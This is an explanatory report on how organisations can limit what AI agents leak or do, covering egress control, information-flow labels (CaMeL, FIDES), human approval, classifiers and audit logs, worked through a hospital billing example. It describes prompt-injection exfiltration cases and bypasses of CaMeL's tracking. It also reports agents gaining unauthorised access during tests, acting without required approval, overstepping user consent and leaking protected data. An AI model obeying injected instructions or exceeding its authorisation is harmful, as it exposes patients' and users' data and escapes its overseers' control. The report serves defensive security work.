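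Small mistakes in a boundary can defeat it. A file in a shared folder may be a link to another file elsewhere on the computer, so the software has to follow the link before it checks the location. A boundary can also fail because it takes effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of vulnerabilities in which Claude Code ran code from a project before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code now loads a project's settings only after the user accepts. The billing agent's limits must likewise be in place before it opens its first account.

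### The network exit and two leaks

Egress control is the last check before data leaves the agent's environment. Typically, the hospital lists the addresses that the environment may contact and blocks all others. If the agent's program tries to upload the report to an unlisted website, the connection fails, regardless of why the agent tried it.

An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why it is useful for blocks to apply regardless of motive. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent confidential credentials to an outside address in 24 of the team's 25 runs of that prompt. The model's defences against prompt injection were little help because, as Anthropic explains, they depend on what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. An egress control would have blocked the transfer, and a file restriction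 would have stopped the agent from reading the credentials.

Data can also leak through an approved address. In a second case, which an outside party reported to Anthropic, files from a user's folder ended up in an attacker's account even though Cowork's network limit worked as designed. The limit checked where the traffic was going and allowed it because the account was on Anthropic's own service, an approved address that Cowork must contact to work.

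A limit tied to the user's own session would have stopped that leak, and Anthropic has since added one. A program inside the virtual machine now rejects any request to the service without that machine's own session token. The company concluded that approving an address gives access to every function available there. It also noted that the network control it had built itself had failed, while the widely used isolation software had worked in all its products.

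The same lesson applies to the email to Bob. When the hospital approved the mail service's address, it also approved mail to anyone the service can reach. A narrower design would let the agent's environment contact only a gateway inside the hospital. The gateway would hold the mail credential and accept only one outgoing operation, delivering the reviewed report to Alice. The network exit could then stay simple, because the gateway would check the recipient.

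Someone also has to confirm that the block on outside connections works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth in that search. The hospital can check more directly by trying to reach an unapproved address from inside the agent's environment, before the first report and after every configuration change.

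## Controlling data after an agent has read it

A gateway that accepts mail only for Alice controls where the billing agent's report can go, but not what the report contains. If the hospital also lets the agent open clinical notes to explain odd balances, the contents of a note can end up in the draft, the agent's memory and the email to Alice, even though nobody decided that Alice should read clinical notes. The hospital can give the agent less data to begin with, or track the data as the agent uses it.

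### Giving the agent less data

Data minimisation means supplying only the data a task needs. For the monthly report, the hospital could supply the 400 approved rows without the diagnosis column and replace each patient's name with a code that only the hospital's software can reverse. Because the agent never receives the diagnosis column or the names, it cannot leak them, even if it follows instructions in a hostile note.

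Data is harder to trim by rule when it is free text or when requests vary. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) gives that job to a separate language model, which sees the user's data and the task but has no contact with the outside party. It selects the data that is appropriate for the task. A second model talks to the outside party and has access only to that selection. The paper tests this design against messages that invent a reason to share data, such as an alien invasion that the agent can help stop by disclosing its user's details. With one such message, the share of private data protected by an ordinary Gemini Ultra agent fell from 94% to 45%, while AirGapAgent protected 97%. Gemini Ultra is an old model, but the protection from separating the two models does not depend on the second model's ability to resist such messages.

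*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) measured how much sensitive detail can be masked in real chatbot prompts before the answers get worse. The search began with as many sensitive details as possible removed, then restored them step by step, first as a vaguer phrase ("a city in the U.S." for "New York") and then in full, until a judging model found the answer as good as the original. With GPT-5, 85.7% of the details could be removed and another 8.6% made vaguer. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, only 19.3% could be removed. A hospital that runs a small model on its own machines to keep data in-house may therefore have to give it more sensitive details.

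The search finds the minimum by trying many versions of a prompt. When asked instead to predict which details they needed, models did poorly and often kept a vaguer version of a detail they could have dropped.

Filtering also makes tasks fail when it removes data they need. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that strips unnecessary personal data from an agent's tool calls. With three commercial and open models, it reduced a measure of exposure by 85.1–95.6%. On 50 outside scenarios that its developers had not tailored it to, the reduction was 89.1%, but only 60% of tasks succeeded. At the hospital, a filter that removed payment histories would leave the agent unable to explain an odd balance.

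### How labels follow data

When the agent does need sensitive data, the hospital can attach an information-flow label, a mark that travels with the data and records who may receive it or how far it may be trusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use a set of permitted readers as one kind of label. If an agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, the readers of *z* are those who may read both inputs:

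*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

Software lets the agent send *z* to a set of recipients *T* only if *T* ⊆ *R*(*z*), because anyone outside *R*(*z*) could learn from *z* about an input they are not allowed to see.

| Item | Permitted readers |
|---|---|
| Billing data | Billing staff, Alice |
| Clinical notes | Clinicians, billing staff |
| Summary of both | Billing staff |

Alice cannot be given the summary, although she is allowed to see the billing data used in it. Clinicians cannot be given it either, because they are not allowed to see the billing data. If the agent tries to email the summary to Alice, the check blocks the email.

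Another kind of label tracks whether data is trusted. Anything derived from an untrusted input is also untrusted. The hospital's list of approved accounts is trusted, but a patient's note is not, and a rule can forbid the agent to use untrusted text as grounds for sending mail.

Labels tend to grow stricter as the work goes on. Software cannot determine which parts of a language model's context influenced its output, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. Once the billing agent has read one clinical note, everything it writes in that session takes on the note's label, even a total of the balances. To avoid this, the hospital could compute the totals in a separate session that contains no clinical notes. Costa and colleagues also mention methods that identify which messages influenced a response and regenerate it from those alone, so that it can carry a looser label.

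### What Alice could receive

Declassification is an authorised decision to release data that its label would hold back. Suppose the agent's summary contains these lines:

| Line in the summary | What must go before Alice can receive it |
|---|---|
| "The 400 accounts owe $612,000 in total." | Nothing |
| "Account 212 fell by $900 because the patient's operation was cancelled for a heart condition." | The reason |
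| "Check accounts 118, 212 and 305." (The agent picked them because their notes mention addiction.) | The whole line |

A search for medical terms would find nothing in the last line, but the choice of accounts reveals something about those patients to anyone who knows or guesses how the agent selected them.

Deleting words does not change the label, because the software computed the label from the sources. Someone with authority over the clinical notes, or a rule that person has approved, must release the edited version to Alice. Writing her a new version from billing data alone is often simpler, because it needs no declassification.

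Some release rules depend on the form of an answer. Costa and colleagues let a label include the answer's type, so that a policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text. This works fairly well against prompt injection, since an attacker can fit little into one bit. It protects secrets much less, because even one bit can be sensitive, as in the answer to "Has this patient had psychiatric treatment?" Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) left declassification out of the system they describe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve the individual tool call instead.

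### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines labels with a strict separation between planning and reading. The separation follows a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes the whole plan as a short program.
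2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns values such as a date or a name.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their tags against a policy.

For the monthly report, the program might fetch the approved accounts, ask the quarantined model to explain each odd balance, and email the result to Alice. If a patient's note asks for a copy to be sent to Bob, only the quarantined model receives that note. The note could corrupt an explanation, but it cannot add a step that emails Bob. If an explanation draws on clinical notes, its tag excludes Alice as a reader, and a policy that checks who may read the data blocks the email.

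The separation guarantees that untrusted data cannot add steps to the plan, though it can influence which planned branch the program takes. However, the planner must write a program for data it has not seen. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same completion rate for CaMeL, 29.97%. Both papers propose rival systems, and neither rerun used CaMeL's original test setup. CaMeL also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input and 2.73 times as much output as for an undefended agent on the median task.

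CaMeL lowers task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialist agents. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These runs had no policies on data, so the figures exclude the loss from enforcing reader labels, which can be large. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), switching on CaMeL's policies roughly halved its completion of AgentDojo's banking tasks, to 18 of 48 runs.

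CaMeL's tracking has not been proven to catch every leak, and Garby and colleagues found ways around it. A program could set a public marker to "high" and change it to "low" only if a patient's secret balance is below $1,000. Otherwise the change never runs, so the marker keeps its public label even though it now reveals that the balance is at least $1,000. The program can then send an email that depends on the marker. CaMeL's retry loop can also leak data, because whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret. Repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

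### From one CaMeL agent to several

The billing agent's handoff to the reviewing agent creates a different weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained hidden instructions to email a copy to an outside address. The first two agents kept those instructions away from their planners. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a trusted request and added the outside email to its plan.

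The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models with 949 attacked cases each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the benchmark may be too easy for the newest models. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

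Other successors change when and how the checks happen. CaMeLoT examines the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can enforce rules about order, such as requiring a completed review before any email to Alice. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the failure and the planner tries again. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer screen and uses a separate model to read the screenshots.

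Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and had a computer check the proof that its label tracking works. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks and completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. It can complete more tasks because it allows endorsement, which means treating chosen untrusted data as trusted. Both successful attacks exploited endorsement. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

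### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES around the ordinary agent loop, in which the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread or have a quarantined model answer a question about the data. It can also open the variable, but then the whole conversation takes on the stricter label. The billing agent could thus put an explanation into its report without reading the patient's note that the explanation is based on.

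FIDES checks two rules before a tool call. The decision to act must rest only on trusted data, and every recipient must be permitted to read the data. Kolluri and colleagues, who used the same policies in later tests, explain that a tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one rule, because a release decided in a trusted context is probably intentional. The hospital should require both, because otherwise a clerk's genuine but mistaken request could send clinical notes to Alice.

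If labels are correct and tools are trustworthy, FIDES blocks direct flows of secret data to people who are not authorized to read it. However, an observer could still infer information from the sequence of tool calls. For example, if the agent contacted the psychiatric billing office only about certain patients, the contact itself would reveal something about those patients.

In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. Hiding data in variables mainly recovered some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise have blocked:

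| Tasks completed without an attack | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Travel is the exception. Many of its tools could run in an untrusted context, so FIDES added difficulty without much benefit. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

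Kolluri and colleagues object to comparing such systems with an agent that has no checks, since real products usually require human approval for consequential actions. Their successor to FIDES, Prudentia, gives the planner information about the labels and rules so it can avoid steps the checks would block. Using o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email contains ten legitimate to-do items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

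### Harmless records that become sensitive together

Reader labels do not stop Alice from working out one patient's debt by subtracting one total from another. Both totals come from billing data, so the intersection rule permits her to read each total and the difference between them.

The hospital therefore needs a record of what each recipient already has. GAAP, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. With such a history, the hospital could refuse Alice a new total if its list of patients differed from an earlier one by fewer than ten. But she could still work out one patient's debt by asking for the total for 201 patients, then the totals for two separate groups of 100 of them, and subtracting. The rule would allow all three requests because every pair of lists differs by at least 100 patients. Fixing the monthly report's contents in advance would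 be safer than judging each new request.

Masking has a similar weakness, because the remaining text may reveal the masked details. A note without its diagnosis can still name a drug that doctors prescribe for only one condition. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having two other models try to recover the hidden details from each minimised prompt, and the models recovered little. But they tested one message at a time, so an attacker with several related records could recover more.

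### Memory that outlasts the task

In January, the billing agent may still have a line in its memory from December: "Account 305 disputes a psychiatric bill." If the agent saved the line as plain text, without its label, it could include the line in a January task for a different recipient. DelegateGuard, from Tran-Truong and colleagues, avoids this by keeping the labels on data that an agent reads back from shared memory. Trust labels must persist too, or the agent could mistake a hostile instruction saved in December for its own note and follow it in January.

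A stored label can also go out of date. If the hospital changes auditors in January, a copied list of readers will still name Alice. The hospital can avoid this by linking each stored item to its source and checking the current permissions whenever the agent uses the item. For a routine monthly report, it could simply delete the agent's working memory after each run and keep only a short list of unexplained balances.

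There is little evidence about how often agents leak data this way. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks that run agents in live environments still cover only one task per episode. Benchmarks usually focus on final outputs, but according to *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026), AgentLeak examines leakage through internal messages and shared memory.

### Can models judge what to share with whom?

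Nobody can write a label for every combination of fact and recipient, so organisations also rely on the model's own judgement. Researchers usually test that judgement against contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory, which defines privacy as a flow of information that fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient may properly share a diagnosis with a doctor in confidence, but including it in an auditor's report would break the norm.

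*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task placed protected details next to the information the agent needed. A detail counted as protected only if a model judged that sharing it was wrong while playing each of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and a further check confirmed that a privacy law or regulation prohibited the disclosure. The agent could finish every task without the protected details, and no instruction asked for them.

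In one example, a recruiting coordinator asked GPT-6 Astra to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent found a sensitive background-check record and included it in the update. The table shows how often some of the agents disclosed at least one protected detail to someone who should not have received it.

| Model and agent software | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
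|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These figures do not estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to tempt the agents, for example by asking for a more self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. They also did not show the tested agents the privacy rules. The comparisons between agents are more informative. All 12 completed at least 93% of the tasks, so being good at the work did not ensure that an agent protected sensitive data. The share of tasks in which Opus 5 leaked was 11 percentage points higher under OpenClaw than under Claude Code, so a hospital would need to test the model together with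 the software that runs it.

The agents were better at protecting data that looks sensitive in any context. On average they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A filter that searches for card numbers would therefore add protection where the models already do best. The agents also broke health-privacy rules less often than broad data-protection rules, which is mildly encouraging for the billing agent. But if a manager asked it to make Alice's report "self-contained", the request would encourage disclosure in much the same way as the test did. If the agent then included the clinical notes, their reader label would still stop the email.

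## Asking a person to approve each action

Fixed rules can stop the billing agent from emailing Bob, but they cannot determine whether this month's report is ready for Alice. Many organisations leave that decision to a person. Before the email goes out, the harness pauses the agent and asks the billing manager for approval.

### What a yes covers

Each tool usually has a setting that determines when the agent has to ask. In Anthropic's apps, users can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so Claude might read a calendar freely but ask before sending an invitation. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June and found that Claude once created an email draft without asking, even though "needs approval" was selected. This apparently happened because a model had inferred consent from the user's request.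 The hospital should therefore test such a setting with a harmless message before relying on it.

The manager also needs enough information to judge the request. Compare two versions:

*The billing agent wants to use send_email. Continue?*

*Send December-report.pdf to Alice at her confirmed outside address. The file contains totals for the 400 approved accounts and no names. The hospital cannot recall it once sent.*

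The first could refer to any message to anyone. The second names the recipient, the attachment and the effect. Ordinary software should fill in these details from the actual tool call and file, because an agent that has followed a hostile note might describe its email misleadingly. Programmers face a similar problem when asked to approve commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

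The manager's approval should apply only to that file and that address. If the agent changes the report afterwards, the software should ask again. It can detect a change by computing a short code from the file's contents at approval and comparing it with one computed just before sending. The approval should also expire, for example after one use or at the end of the day. Michael and Roesner found that users of Claude Cowork could not revoke an old session's access to a folder, and that the access still worked when they reopened the session.

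A refusal needs a defined scope too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that tools distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. If the manager refuses because the file contains names, the agent should remove them and ask again. If the manager refuses because the report must not leave the hospital yet, the agent should not look for another way to send it.

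### What reviewers miss

A request can look harmless when the problem arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the hospital's. A user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it.

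Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact file, recipient and other arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
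| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last display shows what went into the attachment and who would receive it, and links each claim to the relevant log entry. Its advantage over the plain log could be due to chance. When the violation depended on several intermediate steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Real reviewers see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and may be less alert.

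Reviewers often can't tell when they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent. When they missed a hidden defect, they had still checked the agent's work, but not in a way that could reveal it. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new display of an agent's steps raised people's confidence, especially when they were wrong. The billing manager could likewise confirm that every total adds up and still miss an account that isn't on the approved list. Software should compare the report with the list and include the result in the approval request.

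### Approval fatigue

People who see many requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in May that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts. Adding a sandbox where the agent could work without asking cut prompts by 84%. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble.

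A high approval rate does not prove that people were careless. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer would have approved 93% of them. The 84% figure is based on the number of prompts rather than accidents, so it can't show how much safer the work became. Experienced users may interrupt more because they notice more, or because they have let more actions through. The users were mostly programmers, who can often judge a command better than a billing clerk could.

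Survey answers give some evidence of fatigue. Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about permissions, and 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they had become less careful over time. One said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives much stronger evidence, from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in an artificial coding environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran whatever the tester answered. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the figures may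 exaggerate ordinary carelessness. But the researchers knew that each planted command was dangerous, which removes the main ambiguity in the approval rate.

The same article reports that users approved 97% of ordinary prompts, higher than the earlier figure, but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. They may have rejected many of these plans because they preferred another method, but they were not approving everything by reflex.

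Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Approval rates as evidence for promotion

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's criteria for promoting an agent, a 95% acceptance rate counts as evidence of accuracy. Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts, so similarly lenient reviewers could pass an agent almost regardless of its quality.

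Suppose reviewers accept every good recommendation and catch a fraction *d* of the bad ones. If a fraction *e* of the recommendations are bad, the acceptance rate is

*A* = 1 − *e* × *d*.

An acceptance rate of at least 95% therefore guarantees only that *e* is no greater than 0.05/*d*.

| Share of bad recommendations that reviewers catch | Largest share of bad recommendations that can pass the gate |
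|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 37% |
| 5%, as late in the testers' sessions | 100% |

Reviewers can also block safe actions. In Hossain and colleagues' study, they rejected 14% of safe requests even with the best display, so an agent that made no mistakes would have scored about 86%.

To interpret an approval rate, the hospital has to estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output. Suppose the billing agent proposes 400 corrections to odd balances and a clerk accepts 388, or 97%. The hospital has also mixed in 20 deliberately wrong corrections, which its software discards whatever the clerk decides. If the clerk rejects 10 of the 20, the estimated catch rate is 50%. The 12 rejections among the agent's own corrections then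 imply that about 24 were bad and the clerk accepted about 12 of them. With only 20 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%, which would put the number of bad corrections between 17 and 40.

This check measures the clerk's attention only to the kinds of error the hospital plants. If those errors were obvious, the check would overstate how well the clerk catches subtle ones, such as a payment credited to another patient with the same surname. Planting errors frequently would also keep the clerk unusually alert. The calculation assumes that the clerk's 12 rejections were all correct, so a second person should check them.

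Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could misuse the data to judge staff, and that people may try to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully. Approval rates can also mislead developers, because a model trained on users' approvals may learn to write confident summaries that tired people accept.

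### Asking less often

Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make the outcome less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention falls with each request, and finds that the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the risky actions. The result comes from a model, not from observing people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured during its testers' sessions.

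A common way to reduce approval requests is to ask only before actions that reach outside the organisation or can't be undone. Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI* asks staff and students to require confirmation before an agent sends messages, changes permissions, deletes data or makes purchases. It also recommends trial runs that change nothing and starting with small batches. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adds ambiguous steps and steps outside the task's usual scope to the actions that need confirmation. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's Operator agent asked before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

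At the hospital, this approach would require approval for the email to Alice but not for opening each of the 400 accounts. The database still has to block access to the other 49,600, since an agent could read them all without taking an outward action.

A person can instead approve the whole plan before work starts. Claude Code's Plan Mode shows users the intended steps, which they can edit and then approve all at once. This approval should not cover data or recipients that the agent adds later.

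The hospital could also make approvals reusable. Yan (2026) tested a broad version of this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of the seven. Those who first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things, blocked about 40%.

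People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules settled little in advance. They then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions referred to them for approval. They saw fewer prompts than the first group (an average of 10.9 instead of 18) but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting rules. They felt as much in control as the other groups.

Yan suggests narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular recipient and requires approval for anyone else. For the hospital, a rule might allow the reviewed monthly report to go to Alice's confirmed address until June, and require a new approval if the address or the report's columns change. People do not necessarily write rules this narrow. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules covered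 every program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

### Letting a classifier decide

A second language model, used as a classifier, can take over routine approval decisions from a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which fixed rules first allow low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing files inside the project. The classifier makes a quick decision on every other action and reasons at more length only about those it flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It also does not receive the contents of files and web pages, which makes hidden instructions less likely to reach it.

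When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

Anthropic reports that the classifier stops about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. If 10 of the agent's 10,000 actions are overeager, the expected number that get through is

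10 × (1 − 0.83) = 1.7.

The classifier also wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless actions, or 40 of the other 9,990. Only about one block in six would therefore stop a real problem, although a false alarm often means just one more attempt.

The 83% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true share of overeager actions that get through could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or roughly one to three of the 10. All the cases came from people using Claude Code, which makes them weak evidence about billing work.

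In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. Similarly, if a billing manager wrote "get this to Alice today" and the mail service failed, a classifier might treat the message as approval to upload the report to a public file-sharing site.

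In the August test, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the planted commands that the testers had seen. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share stopped to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Both studies come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

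### The case for keeping a person at the gate

A classifier can predict whether the billing manager would consent, but it has no authority to consent for the hospital. It may also lack the information that Alice's contract ended yesterday, or that the hospital has promised a patient not to share a disputed bill. The manager can know both facts and has the authority to stop the report. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

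People can also stop harm that they have not identified. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched agents use websites with manipulative designs. They often ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the full terms, and this protected them from tricks they had not noticed. However, some participants missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the screen. People's refusals also help improve classifiers. Some of the 52 cases behind the 83% figure are in the data because an Anthropic employee rejected the action.

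The testers' low catch rate may not apply to a manager who approves one email a month and knows the recipient, a situation none of these studies tested. Even a monthly approval can become a habit, especially if the previous eleven reports were fine. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who only supervise also lose the skill to spot errors, and recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI. The manager could prepare one report a year by hand. Each approval request could also highlight what has changed since the previous month, to give the manager something specific to check.

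If a person had to decide on every flagged action, many that a classifier correctly flagged would still be approved. In a third group in Yan's study, a model flagged all seven excessive actions for participants to review, and they approved 46% of them. Software can block clear violations without a person's decision. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. With one agent, it cut the number of attacked runs that ended in a forbidden action from 52 of 120 to 6, while completed ordinary tasks fell from 104 to 100.

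The hospital can therefore make the block on mail to Bob final, with no way to override it. The manager would approve or reject only reports addressed to Alice, and would see the file, its sources and the result of the check against the approved list.

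## Logs, monitoring and withdrawal of access

Once the December report has gone to Alice, the hospital's checks can no longer stop its contents from leaving. If a patient complains in March that someone outside the hospital knew about a psychiatric bill, staff need an audit log to work out which agent opened the account, who authorised it and where the data went. Monitoring software can also read the log while an agent is working and alert someone who can stop the agent.

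### What one log entry must hold

The entry for the billing agent's email to Alice could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time and number | 31 December, 15:04:12; entry 815 |
| Agent | Billing agent's service account, with the versions of its model and harness |
| User | Billing manager, as owner of the service account |
| Grant | December report, version 3 |
| Tool and arguments | *send_email*; Alice's confirmed address; December-report.pdf and its hash |
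| Data touched | Totals from 400 accounts, read in entries 402–801; permitted readers are billing staff and Alice |
| Decision | Allowed by the mail rule; billing manager approved this file at 14:58; first use of a single-use approval |
| Result | Mail service accepted the message and returned a message number |
| Previous entry | Hash of entry 814 |

A hash is a short code that software uses to detect a change in a file or a log entry. An auditor can use the file's hash to confirm that the report Alice received is the one the manager approved.

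The grant needs a version number because the hospital may change the list of approved accounts later. Without the number, an auditor might compare December's reads with March's list. The entry also records how many times the agent has used the approval. Shah and Kathrotia describe how an agent that retries, delegates or resumes after a crash can carry out one approved action several times, with a new single-use token each time.

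*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar record with eight fields. It keeps the action that the model proposed separate from the command that ran, since software between the two may change it. Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search of an ordinary log for security-rule decisions returned 79 matches, of which one was correct. A search by field returned only that one. The researchers planted the incident and wrote the queries themselves, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

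### Why a transcript is not enough

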